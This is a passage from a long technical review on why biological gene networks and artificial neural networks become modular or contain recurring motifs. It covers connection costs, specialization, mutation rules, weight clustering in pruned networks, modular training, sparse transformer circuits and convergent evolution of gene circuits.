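A habitat can also vary without posing modularly varying goals. The temperature and food supply in soil change, but the theory applies only if the changes recombine a stable set of subtasks, and do so often enough for selection to keep the modules. Clune and colleagues call the theory the leading hypothesis, but say it is unclear how many natural environments meet either condition.

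### A price on every link

Clune and colleagues tested an explanation that doesn't require a changing environment. If links reduce fitness, selection should remove those that a network can do without, and the remaining links might form modules. They evolved networks on the unchanging "left and right" retina task, with 1,000 networks per run and 25,000 generations. Fifty runs selected for performance alone, and another 50 also selected for less wiring, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of all links after the program had placed the nodes to minimize this sum. Wiring affected selection only a quarter of the time, because selection on performance is probably stronger in nature.

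| Result | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one node that solves each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

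The last two rows come from additional runs, in which Clune and colleagues took networks that had solved one task perfectly and switched them to the other.

Networks evolved with a connection cost performed better, even though they were also selected to keep that cost low. Clune and colleagues think this may be because they had fewer links and nodes to tune. A separate search found networks with perfect performance at almost every combination of connection cost and modularity, so selection for performance alone would not favor modular networks. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular.

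Modular networks might also process information more efficiently. Tosh (2016), in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, starts from a finding that large modular networks are slightly more efficient than large non-modular ones. But in the paper's simulations, this advantage was not enough to make modularity evolve.

The connection-cost result is fairly robust. It also appeared when the cost was just the number of links, when the inputs were in random positions, and in two sets of logic tasks. Clune and colleagues also found a higher *Q* on a task that does not divide into parts, deciding whether any four pixels were on. That last result calls for caution, because networks with few links tend to have a high *Q* anyway. Sparseness alone is less likely to explain why the left and right inputs were separated in 56% of runs. *Guiding Neuroevolution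 with Structural Objectives* (2019) reports similar experiments in which selecting directly for a high *Q* produced that separation in only 22% of runs, compared with 92% when the researchers rewarded that specific division.

It is much less certain that links burden cells enough to make their networks modular. In a brain, a long connection takes up space, material and energy, and several studies suggest that evolution has kept total wiring length short. A transcription factor needs no wire to reach a gene, and an extra binding site of ten bases lengthens *E. coli*'s DNA by only about two parts in a million. The AI Safety Camp team raised this objection too. For selection against extra links to be the main cause of modularity everywhere, it would have to matter in nearly every kind of biological signaling, including the molecules that bacteria use as signals.

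Clune and colleagues suggest that cells might be constrained by limited room for binding sites near a gene and limited surface on a protein for others to attach to, and that additional steps in a signaling pathway could delay an urgent response. They present these as hypotheses for future work, and their simulations do not show how large these effects are.

### One network, several patterns

Every cell in an animal's body has nearly the same genes, but a muscle cell and a nerve cell use them differently. The same gene network therefore has to settle into different patterns of activity in different cell types. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, asked whether this requirement could cause modules to evolve.

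The simulated networks had ten genes, each either on or off, and evolved in 200 separate populations. For the first 500 generations, selection favored networks that settled into one pattern of gene activity. For the next 1,500, it favored networks that could produce both that pattern and a second one from different starting conditions, as the same network might in two parts of a body. Five genes had the same activity in both patterns, and the other five differed.

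Modularity rose in most of the populations, and the two groups of genes tended to end up in separate modules. If a gene must be on in both patterns but its main activator is on in only one, the gene is likely to switch off when it shouldn't. Selection therefore removes links like this between the two groups. Adding a third pattern that split the genes into smaller groups increased modularity further. When all ten genes had to change, no such conflict arose between groups, and modularity did not increase.

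This resembles the theory of modularly varying goals, in which the population has to mutate every time the goal changes, except that here one genotype meets all the goals and modularity persists in a constant environment. For instance, *E. coli* can switch from glucose to lactose without a mutation because its regulators respond within its lifetime. In *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011) similarly suggest that metabolic modules may be a by-product of having to survive in more than one chemical environment.

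Espinosa-Soto later compared the effects of specialization and sparseness. In 475 populations that evolved to produce two patterns, the average network's modularity went from 0.1 standard deviations below that of its shuffled versions to 2.6 above. These networks had about 30 of the 100 possible links, and networks with about 70 gained about half as much modularity. When selection favored a single pattern, cutting the number of links from about 40 to about 20 did not raise modularity above chance. So in this model, having few links strengthens the effect of specialization but can't replace it.

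The 12 developmental networks fit the theory, because each can produce several patterns. In the network that controls flower formation in the plant *Arabidopsis*, one module contains genes that determine whether a growing tip makes a flower, and another contains genes that separate reproductive organs from petals and sepals. But Espinosa-Soto did not compare these networks with natural ones that produce only one pattern, so their modularity could have another cause.

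An older theory also attributes modularity to interference between groups of genes. If selection is changing one trait, such as beak length, while keeping another the same, links between the genes for the two traits hinder it. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner find this plausible and note that such selection is common, but the population-genetic models they cite did not produce more modularity. They suggest those models may have used too simple a relationship between genes and traits.

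### Mutations that multiply

The theories so far rely on selection against certain links. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, looked instead at how mutations change the strength of a link. Most simulations add a random number to the strength, but multiplying by a random number is usually more realistic for a cell. Mutations change the energy with which a protein binds to DNA, and the strength of binding depends exponentially on that energy. For example, two mutations that each halve the strength together leave a quarter of it.

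This difference matters even when all the solutions are equally good. In one simulated task, two links, *a* and *b*, only had to add up to 1. Populations spread out over all the combinations when mutations were added to the links, but collected where one link was near 1 and the other near 0 when mutations were multiplied. A weak link tends to stay weak under multiplication. If *b* is 0.01, multiplying it by a number between 0.5 and 1.5 changes it by at most 0.005, but adding a number between −0.5 and 0.5 could make it 0.51. Multiplication can also weaken links over time, since a mutation of 0.5 followed by one of 1.5 leaves a link at 75% of its original strength.

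Friedlander and colleagues then evolved three-layer networks, in which signals affect transcription factors, which affect genes. Suppose signal 1 should control only gene 1, and signal 2 only gene 2. Two separate paths would achieve this, but so would a network in which signal 2 activates both transcription factors and the second factor represses gene 1 exactly as much as the first activates it. Infinitely many networks meet the goal, and almost all of them are tangled. Additive mutations produced tangled networks, while multiplicative mutations produced separate paths without a penalty on connections or any change in the goal.

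This is a search bias, because the tangled networks performed just as well. It produces modules only when the network has separate tasks to perform. When every signal had to affect every gene, multiplicative mutations still removed as many links as possible, but there were no separate tasks for modules to match. Populations also got stuck in tangled solutions when selection was too strict.

A general tendency to lose links may not be enough to make networks modular. Clune and colleagues made the loss of a link ten times as likely as the gain of one, without a connection cost, and their networks became neither sparser nor more modular. Friedlander and colleagues' result depends more specifically on weak links staying weak. Their model is linear, so a signal twice as strong has exactly twice the effect, which is not generally true of gene regulation. They argue that the same tendency should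 appear wherever many combinations of link strengths do the same job.

### Growth without a purpose

Copying genes can create modules as well as motifs, because copies that share partners concentrate links in one part of the network. Takemoto cites a model of protein networks by Solé and Valverde in which modularity emerged without any change in goals. Takemoto also developed a growth model and reports that it could account quantitatively for the modularity of metabolic networks.

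Genetic drift, the random change in how common variants are, can separate a gene's jobs after the gene is duplicated. Suppose a gene does two jobs, each controlled by its own stretch of DNA, and the cell duplicates the gene. One copy can lose the stretch for job A without harm. The other copy's stretch for A is then essential, but either copy can still lose its stretch for B. If both are equally likely to lose it, half of the pairs end up with one copy for each job. In the other half, one copy does both jobs and the other does neither. The real share of split pairs would be lower, because some mutations disable a whole gene. Still, the jobs can become separate even if the separation gives the organism no advantage.

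Duplication can also help selection. In *Duplication of Modules Facilitates the Evolution of Functional Specialization*, Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues compared simulated robots whose control networks had no modules, had modules from the start, or could gain them by duplication. Duplicating a module made it easier for the copies to take on different functions.

These accounts probably explain less in *E. coli*, where related transcription factors usually arrived from other bacteria. Gene transfer between bacteria might itself create modules. In the early database, bacteria that had acquired more genes this way had more modular metabolic networks, with a correlation of 0.41. As with habitats, the link weakened in the updated database, where Takemoto found a correlation of 0.15, which was not statistically significant.

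### Telling the explanations apart

The theories make different predictions about when modules form and what they contain.

| Explanation | When modules should form | What a module should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Modularly varying goals | While goals keep recombining the same subtasks | The parts that perform one subtask |
| Connection cost | Where links are expensive, even if the goal is constant | Nodes that need many links to each other |
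| Specialization | When one network has to produce several overlapping patterns | Genes that switch on or off together across the patterns |
| Multiplied mutations | When a task has separable parts and selection is not too strict | The path from one group of signals to its own genes |
| Duplication and drift | As the network grows, whatever the task | Connections inherited from copied genes, with no necessary match to a task |

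The theory of modularly varying goals is weakest at explaining modules that last in constant conditions. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner cite the gene network that divides a fruit fly's body into segments. It behaves as a robust module, and its genes seem to do similar jobs in many kinds of insect. The demands on a fly's segments are unlikely to have kept varying modularly all this time. Specialization explains this module better, because the network has to produce different patterns in different cells of the same embryo.

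Several causes could also contribute to modularity in one organism. In Clune and colleagues' simulations, penalizing connections while alternating goals produced more modularity than doing either alone. Some modules in the brain may result more from pressure to limit wiring, while some in gene networks may result more from specialization. According to Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, a proper test of specialization would compare the gene networks of several related species, but they did not expect maps of those networks to be available soon.

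## Do trained neural networks contain motifs and modules?

Biologists must infer a cell's wiring from incomplete experiments, but a neural network's weights give its complete wiring diagram. Motifs are still hard to count because almost every link the design allows is present. A layer of 400 units that feeds another layer of 400 has 160,000 weights, and after ordinary training hardly any are exactly zero. Researchers therefore either ignore the weak links or prune the network, removing most of its links and retraining what remains. Both choices can affect the result. For instance, a cutoff for weak links can create false hubs and clusters, as it can in biological maps.

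### What the design settles in advance

Many neural networks pass signals only forward, so they can't contain a cycle however they are trained. The design also affects how many feed-forward loops (FFLs) to expect. Suppose 50 units stand in a fixed order, and each sends a link to each later unit with probability 0.2. There are 19,600 ways to choose three units, and three units form an FFL if all three possible links between them exist. Without any training, we should expect

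19,600 × 0.2³ ≈ 157

FFLs, with a standard deviation of about 29.

This network has about 245 links. A null model that placed them at random, in any direction, would produce about 118 FFLs and 39 cycles on average. Compared with that null model, the untrained network would seem to have a third more FFLs than expected by chance and a striking lack of cycles, only because its links all point forward.

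The multilayer perceptron is the simplest common network design and the easiest to analyze. Its units sit in layers, and each layer sends links only to the next. It cannot contain FFLs, the motif biologists have studied most, because the direct link from A to C would have to skip B's layer. Motif studies of perceptrons count other patterns, such as the bi-fan and the diamond.

### Motifs before and after training

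In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, Zambra, Maritan and Testolin (2020) trained small perceptrons to sort artificial data into four classes. The main network had 31 inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and four outputs. One data set had a tree-like structure and the other consisted of separate clusters. Zambra and colleagues chose the random starting weights in three ways, discarded weights close to zero, and compared the counts of four-node and five-node patterns with those in randomized networks.

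The results for four-node patterns looked similar across both data sets and all three kinds of starting weights. Several of the common patterns, including the diamond, are also common in cells' signaling networks. But with two of the three kinds of starting weights, much of the final result was present before training. Learning changed the counts most when the starting weights were small.

Motifs in an untrained network can't be a product of learning. They most likely come from the network's layered structure, which a randomized network may not keep. Zambra and colleagues acknowledge that some of their four-node motifs might come from the perceptron's design. They suggest starting with networks in which the usual motifs are rare and checking whether training makes them common.

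They also found that networks with a stronger initial motif pattern learned faster, and suggested that useful motifs gave these networks a head start. That is hard to establish from this experiment, because researchers had developed both faster methods to make training easier, for reasons unrelated to motifs.

In *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2025) compared larger networks, and many more of them. They trained 350 perceptrons, each from different random weights, to compute the forces and torques that would move a simulated hawkmoth from one state of flight to another. They then repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained, until only 2% of the weights were left. For each network, they generated 1,000 random networks with the same number of units and links in every layer.

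All 350 networks differed from the random networks in similar ways. Chains, in which one unit feeds a second that feeds a third, were rarer. Most other patterns were more common, including two units that feed the same unit, one unit that feeds two others, and the bi-fan. On average, each pattern's count was about 10 or more standard deviations from its expected value.

However, unlike Milo's null model for *E. coli*, this one did not keep the number of links at each unit, so hubs alone could account for some of the departures from chance. The number of pairs that converge on a shared target depends only on how many incoming links each unit has, and the number of three-unit chains depends only on each unit's links in and out. Zahn and colleagues counted eight patterns, and shuffling the links by Milo's method would not change how often five of them occur. The large z-scores for those five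 show that pruning concentrated links on certain units, but they don't show which units those links connect.

The 350 networks also shared a design, a task and a pruning method, any of which could have made their motif counts similar. Zahn and colleagues propose comparing pruning methods, and comparing tasks would be just as useful. If networks that had learned a task unrelated to flight had the same motifs, we could learn little from the motifs about how a network controls a moth.

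### What a coherent or incoherent loop does in a neural network

A positive weight acts like activation and a negative weight like repression, so an FFL in a neural network can also be coherent or incoherent. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging network motifs to improve artificial neural networks*, analyzed 882,000 small motifs to find out how the two kinds differ. Zhang writes in *A 1,805-day exploration revealing how network structure shapes artificial neural networks* that the team built its own database of motifs because it could not control motifs precisely in evolved networks. For comparison, the team used a "collider," an FFL without the link from A to B.

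Zhang and colleagues found that incoherent loops could represent a richer set of functions than coherent ones. One reason is that an incoherent loop's output can rise and then fall as its input increases. Suppose A sends its value *x* to both B and C, and B passes on to C only the amount by which *x* exceeds 1. If B adds this amount to C, the output rises with a slope of 1 until *x* is 1, and with a slope of 2 after that. If B instead subtracts twice this amount, the output rises until *x* is 1 and then falls, reaching zero when *x* is 2. A coherent loop can't reverse direction like this if each unit's output only rises with its input.

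In 97,240 training experiments on networks with fixed wiring, early learning in networks with coherent loops was concentrated in regions where the output changes steeply. Zhang told KAUST, the Saudi university where the work took place, that this could slow learning and distort what the network learns. Networks with incoherent loops learned more evenly and handled noise better both during and after training.

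Noise favored coherent loops in Estrella Dzib and Holehouse's simulated gene networks, but those networks only had to hold one pattern of activity steady. The networks in Zhang's study had to learn how an output varies. Neither kind of loop is more robust in general, so predicting which one to expect requires specifying both the task and the noise.

The study also doesn't show that ordinary training produces incoherent loops. An advantage can make a wiring common only if the search can select among wirings, as in neuroevolution, where a program evolves a network's links as well as its weights. Zhang first noticed the effects of structure in such networks. In ordinary training, engineers fix the wiring and gradient descent changes only the weights, though it can turn a coherent loop into an incoherent one by changing the sign of a weight.

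### Clusters in the weights

Modules are easier to look for than motifs in a densely connected network, because the measure can take account of how strong each link is. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated the units of image classifiers as nodes and used the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, as the strength of the link. An algorithm then divided the units into *k* clusters, trying to keep strong links inside them. The score of the result is

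n-cut = Σ (strength of links leaving a cluster) / (total strength of links at its units),

where the sum runs over the clusters. Dividing the n-cut by *k* gives roughly the share of link strength that crosses from one cluster to another, so a modular network has a low score.

To see whether a score was unusually low, Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the network again. The table gives their results for perceptrons with 90% of their weights pruned, divided into four clusters. Dropout is a training method that silences a random selection of units at each step. There were ten networks of each kind, and 320 shuffled versions of each.

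| Images | Dropout | Strength crossing clusters, trained | Same, shuffled | Networks more clustered than all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 50% | 51% | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 46% | 51% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 47% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 43% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Small photographs | No | 52% | 50% | 1 of 10 |
| Small photographs | Yes | 46% | 50% | 9 of 10 |

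Most of these differences are statistically clear but small. Even in the most clustered group, 43% of the link strength crosses between clusters. Filan and colleagues called the networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense." Five of the ten networks trained on photographs without dropout were less clustered than any of their shuffled versions.

Shuffling all the weights in a layer destroys hubs, as Zahn's null model does, so hubs might explain some of the difference. A stricter test in the 2020 study partly addresses this objection by shuffling only the weights that survived pruning. This kept the pattern of links, and therefore the number of links at each unit. The trained networks were still more clustered than these shuffled versions, so the placement of strong and weak links also mattered.

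The evidence from other designs is mixed. Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, were each more clustered than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. A medium-sized network trained on small photographs passed a similar test only with both dropout and pruning. Pruning did not help small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across an image. The perceptron results held for 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters, but with two clusters no network differed significantly from its shuffled versions.

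### Learning makes clusters, even without subtasks

Controls in the 2020 study help identify what produced the clusters. In one, networks were trained on images of random dots with random labels, too many to memorize. After pruning, these networks were no more clustered than their shuffled versions, so gradient descent and pruning alone don't account for the effect. Another control used only 3,000 random images. The ten networks trained without dropout memorized all the labels, and each became more clustered than every one of its shuffled versions.

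Networks that memorized random labels were as clustered as networks trained without dropout to recognize clothing. In both, 47% of link strength crossed between clusters. Random labels have no subtasks for separate modules to handle, so the clusters in the clothing networks need not correspond to separate jobs either.

The 2021 study also tested whether a task that divides into parts produces more clustering. Each image showed two digits side by side. Some networks saw only matching pairs and had to name the digit. Others saw pairs that could differ and had to give the last digit of their sum, so it was useful to recognize each digit separately before adding. The networks that learned to add stood out more from their shuffled versions, but they did not have lower n-cut scores than the others. This modestly supports the idea that separable tasks favor modules.

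The evidence for the connection-cost theory was weaker. Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons with a penalty on the total size of the weights, which is roughly equivalent to the cost that produced modules in Clune and colleagues' evolved networks. The penalty lowered the n-cut before pruning but not afterward, and it made the networks less clustered relative to their shuffled versions. Unlike the cost in Clune's main experiment, it did not depend on the distance between units.

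The 2020 study tested whether clusters affect accuracy by disabling one group of units at a time, each made up of a single cluster's units in a single layer. In a network trained on images of clothing, disabling some of these groups lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and by more than disabling any of 100 random groups of the same size did. Many other groups were tiny or made no practical difference. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) extended this work with tests of how much a cluster matters to performance and how consistently its units respond to the same features of the input. Some clusters did well on these tests, including some identified from the weights alone.

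Even the basic finding may depend on how modularity is measured. According to Filan, the team later repeated the clustering experiments with a different measure and found no more modularity than chance would produce.

### Measures that disagree

Different measures can pick out different modules in the same network. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped units by what they do instead of by how strongly they connect. They analyzed 249 perceptrons that recognized handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. They used eight measures of whether two units do similar things, including four "upstream" measures that compared how units respond to inputs and four "downstream" ones that compared how units affect the output or the loss.

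Suppose two units both respond to a curve at the top of a digit, but one makes the network more likely to output 9 and the other makes it less likely to output 7. An upstream measure would put them in the same module, but a downstream measure might not. In Lange's networks, the upstream measures generally produced similar modules to each other, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream modules had little in common with the downstream ones.

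This disagreement was slightly stronger in untrained networks, so training did not create it. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was present before training, while the agreement among upstream measures appeared during training. A researcher who used only downstream measures could therefore mistake a feature of the network's design for something it had learned.

Dropout raised the modularity score more than either of the weight penalties Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to reduce modularity by spreading each function over many units. It raised the score by making units within a module behave almost identically, and the number of modules changed little. This makes sense, because a network that loses random units during training needs spares. But a set of spares isn't a module in the sense of a part with a separable job. The same redundancy may explain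 why dropout increased clustering in Filan's perceptrons.

Even a real division in the wiring doesn't guarantee a division of labor. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* describes an experiment that controlled the wiring directly. The network had two groups of 100 units, and each group received one handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. The groups could do this by each recognizing its own digit and sending the other group only whether that digit was odd or even.

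*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* varied *p*, the fraction of the 10,000 possible links in each direction that existed between the groups. For two equal groups, the modularity score from the previous section becomes

*Q* = ½ × (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*),

which ranges from 0 with every link present to 0.5 with none. At *Q* = 0.35, when about 18% of the links between the groups exist, there was little or no specialization. On two of three measures, specialization began to rise only when *Q* exceeded 0.49, which means keeping fewer than about 1% of those links. On the third, which looked for the weights that mattered most for recognizing each digit, specialization increased from the start but not substantially until *Q* was around 0.4.

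These numbers come from one small design and one task, so 1% isn't a general threshold. But if 18% of the possible links were enough to mix the two groups' functions, there is little reason to expect separate functions in networks as weakly clustered as Filan's perceptrons.

### Training for modules

Engineers can reward modularity during training if modules don't form by themselves. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) begins by measuring how modular ordinary networks are. Its score, *C*, is the share of the total squared weight that lies inside clusters. For a network trained on small photographs and divided into two clusters, *C* was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. The score fell as the number of clusters increased.

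They then divided the units into clusters of equal size, chosen arbitrarily, and trained with a new loss:

new loss = ordinary loss − λ*C*,

where λ sets how much the training rewards links inside the clusters. The reward covers only the weights, and doesn't specify which job each cluster should do.

The clusters nevertheless specialized. In a photograph classifier with four clusters, one cluster could recognize deer with the other three turned off, and the network could not recognize deer without it. A different cluster played the same role for trucks. A small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learned a form of addition perfectly with no weights connecting its clusters.

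Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia text. With the reward, one or two of the four clusters were enough for most of the model's correct predictions. After the same fine-tuning without the reward, many predictions needed three or four. Some layers could be separated more than others without loss of performance, so a language model may not divide equally well everywhere.

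Because the researchers chose the clusters in advance, these experiments show that gradient descent can find solutions that fit given modules, but not that it tends to produce modules on its own. Changing the starting weights can also encourage modularity. Before training, Filan and colleagues divided the units of perceptrons into ten groups, strengthened the weights within groups, and weakened those between them. The trained networks were more clustered and no less accurate. This is a clear case of search bias, because the loss did not reward modules. The method had much less effect in convolutional networks.

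When combined with pruning in small digit classifiers, a direct reward for a low n-cut lowered the average n-cut from 7.1 to 5.5, but test accuracy fell from 93% to 90%. Without pruning, the reward lowered the n-cut and did not reduce accuracy, but the networks were less clustered on average than their own shuffled versions. A lower n-cut is therefore not enough to show that training arranged the links into better modules.

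### Separate computations that look tangled

All these measures could also miss structure. Suppose a network has to copy two inputs, *x* and *y*, to two outputs. The simplest way is to use one hidden unit for each. The hidden units could instead hold *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Half the sum of these is *x*, and half their difference is *y*, so the outputs are the same. The network now has eight links instead of four, and no way of dividing the units separates the two computations, although they are still independent.

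A related problem is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so each unit helps represent several. Clustering weights or counting links between units then won't reveal which features affect which others. A low modularity score therefore means that the units don't divide neatly, but the computation might still divide neatly when described in terms of features.

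One solution is to discourage mixing during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its performance on the task above a set level.

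The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. One unit detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. A later part of the model uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit needs only these two units, two channels in the later part, and five of the channels that carry information between layers.

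This is much better evidence of intelligible structure than a low n-cut, because the researchers could state what each part did and test it by removing parts. But the tasks were simple, and the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, though Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

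This drawback is a reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce such circuits on its own. An ordinary model gains ability by using each unit for many purposes, and the loss doesn't penalize it for being hard to interpret.

### The same picture from two kinds of search

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares evolved and trained networks that produce the same output. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. Each picture comes from a small network that takes the position of a point and returns its color. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train networks to draw the same pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

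The evolved and trained networks produced almost identical pictures of a skull, but their internal structures differed. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could alter one meaningful feature, such as opening the mouth, and leave the rest of the face intact. The evolved network also used the skull's left-right symmetry. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted several unrelated parts of the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network builds related parts of the picture separately, and entangled because one weight affects parts that should be independent.

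This shows that drawing the skull doesn't require a tidy network, and that good performance isn't evidence of one. Evolution doesn't generally produce better structure than gradient descent on this evidence alone, and it produced a tangled circuit on Thompson's chip. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target, so they could keep a skull that looked promising and explore variations on it. This favored networks whose changes produced sensible new pictures. The trained network had to match a single image, and its loss didn't reward the ability to produce sensible variations, such as a skull with its mouth open.

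Training on many skulls, some with open mouths and some with closed ones, would be a fairer test. A network could then adjust the mouth and reuse the rest of the skull, instead of storing each picture separately. Large language models train on data with many such recombinations, so reusable parts would help them more than they would help a network that draws one picture. To check whether the models develop such parts, researchers have to change the proposed parts and observe the effects.

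## Do separate optimization runs arrive at the same circuit?

Evolved and trained networks can produce the same image of a skull in very different ways, so whether separate runs converge depends on what we compare. Two networks converge in behavior if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They converge in representation if they also encode similar information internally, arranged in a similar way, and in mechanism if they compute the output through the same steps.

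For example, two people can both work out that 18 × 5 is 90. If both split 18 into 10 and 8, they share a representation. But one may multiply each part by 5 from memory, while the other adds up five copies of each part.

Convergence in behavior is the least surprising of the three, because selection and training both reward it directly.

### Loops with separate origins

If all the feed-forward loops (FFLs) in a genome were copies of one ancestral loop, evolution would have had to find the pattern only once. Conant and Wagner (2003), in *Convergent evolution of gene circuits*, tested for common ancestry by counting two circuits as related if every pair of genes in corresponding positions had similar sequences.

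The 48 FFLs in the yeast map fell into 44 families, one with five members and 43 with one. Randomized comparisons averaged about 47 families, so the loops were at most slightly more related than expected by chance. The 542 bi-fans fell into 435 families, also within the range expected by chance. None of the 11 FFLs and 27 bi-fans in the *E. coli* data were related. The two species also build the patterns from different genes, as the biologist Matthew Hahn pointed out to *Genome Biology* (2004).

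Conant and Wagner suggested from this result that these circuits might come out much the same if the history of life ran again. They also took it as strong evidence of optimal design, which goes too far. Separate origins rule out wholesale copying as the main source of the loops, but hubs with overlapping targets produce FFLs by chance, and those loops have separate origins too. The test also misses loops that arose partly through duplication, because it requires every pair of genes to match.

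Simulations can rerun evolution. In *Do Motifs Reflect Evolved Function?*, Knabe, Nehaniv and Schilstra (2008) evolved one group of gene networks to perform a single behavior and another to perform two. Motif counts differed more within each group than between the groups, so the counts were a poor guide to what a network did. Knabe and colleagues concluded that the way mutation generates variants can shape wiring more than selection does, especially when many wirings produce the required behavior.

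*The Essential Motif that wasn't there* (2007), an earlier conference paper by the same team, describes a similar experiment in more detail. Each simulated cell received a rhythmic signal and had to produce a wave of a particular shape. In the two-behavior version, two cells with the same genes received the same rhythm, and one also received a constant signal. That cell had to follow the rhythm, while the other had to produce the rhythm's mirror image. Motif counts varied widely among the 80 networks in each group, even when the runs began from the same population.

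The team also removed one binding site from each network. In the single-behavior group, the average error rose by 45 when the site belonged to the network's most overrepresented motif and by 47 when they chose it at random. The standard deviations were about 67, so the motifs were no more important than other parts of the network.

In simulations by Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, selection for ignoring brief signals repeatedly produced AND-gated FFLs. The results may differ because Xiong and colleagues chose a task that the loop is good at and checked the logic of each gate, whereas the 2007 study did not even distinguish activating links from repressing ones. The tasks in the 2007 study were also fairly easy, and the 2007 team suggested that evolution might converge when a problem is harder and has one clearly superior solution.

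### The same pattern from changing wiring

The genes and links in a circuit can also keep changing over evolutionary time while the trait they produce stays the same. Biologists call this developmental system drift.

van der Jagt, Oud and Vroomans (2026), in *System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development*, simulated drift in the growing tip of a plant shoot, where stem cells produce all the tissue above ground. Each simulated tip had 130 cells. Selection favored tips in which two particular genes were active in the right regions, while 12 other genes could be active anywhere.

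Of 20 populations, 15 evolved a good pattern within 50,000 generations. Most regulatory links lasted a few thousand generations at most, but some lasted more than 5,000. Many of these long-lived links were essential to the pattern. One link in a control run without selection lasted 7,100 generations, so a few of the long-lived links may have persisted by chance.

The researchers then made five copies of each of the eight best populations and let them evolve for another 50,000 generations. They set aside two populations because fitness was still rising. In the other six, fitness had leveled off, yet new links gradually replaced even the long-lived ones. The copies diverged from one another about as fast as they diverged from their common ancestor.

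One example shows how a circuit can replace an important link without harm. For about 60,000 generations, gene 0 activated gene 8, and removing that link would have badly damaged the pattern. Then gene 5 began to activate gene 8 as well, so a mutation could delete the original link with little effect on the pattern.

Real plants show signs of the same process. Van der Jagt and colleagues compared conserved stretches of DNA near genes in six flowering species. These stretches often contain regulatory sites. Near one family of flower genes, they found 1,658 such stretches, only three of which occurred in all six species. Some pairs of genes that shared none of these stretches were still active in very similar sets of organs. These results support the simulations but don't confirm their details, because the stretches are only an indirect guide to regulatory links and the measurements averaged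 activity over whole organs.

Drift complicates any comparison between two living species. Their circuits may differ because they have drifted over time, rather than because they have to do different things.

### Gene networks trained by gradient descent

In *From the possible to the optimal*, Friedman, Tkačik and colleagues (2026) optimized thousands of model gene networks with gradient descent. Their results let us see how the number of solutions changes as the task gets stricter.

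The networks had to pattern an embryo. Early in development, a cell's position between head and tail determines what it will become. Molecules called morphogens spread from the ends of the embryo and become scarcer with distance. The model has a row of 90 cell nuclei and four genes, which respond to the morphogens and to one another. Apart from a small basal rate, each gene makes its protein at a rate

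1/(1 + e<sup>−*F*</sup>), where *F* = Σ *H* ln(1 + *c*/*K*) − *F*<sub>0</sub>.

The sum runs over every morphogen and gene that can regulate the gene, and *c* is the regulator's concentration. *H* is the strength of the link, positive for activation and negative for repression. *K* sets the concentration at which the link starts to matter, and *F*<sub>0</sub> is the gene's threshold. Two morphogens give 8 links from morphogens to genes, in addition to the 16 among the genes. Each link has an *H* and a *K*, and each of the four genes has a threshold, which makes 52 parameters. A third morphogen brings the total to 60.

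Friedman and colleagues ran every version of the task 200 times from different random starting values. In each run, the program took 5,000 steps of gradient descent, and at every step it scored a new set of 100 simulated embryos with random variation.

The hardest requirement was scaling. Fruit fly embryos differ in length by about 5%, but their patterns stretch or shrink to fit. A single morphogen can't achieve this, because a gene that switches off where the morphogen falls below a threshold always has its boundary at the same distance from the head. A boundary at the midpoint of a normal embryo would be only 48% of the way along one that is 5% longer.

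Two opposing morphogens can solve the problem. Suppose *A* spreads from the head and *P* from the tail, each starting at a concentration of 1 and falling exponentially at the same rate. If a boundary forms where

ln *A* = *w* ln *P*,

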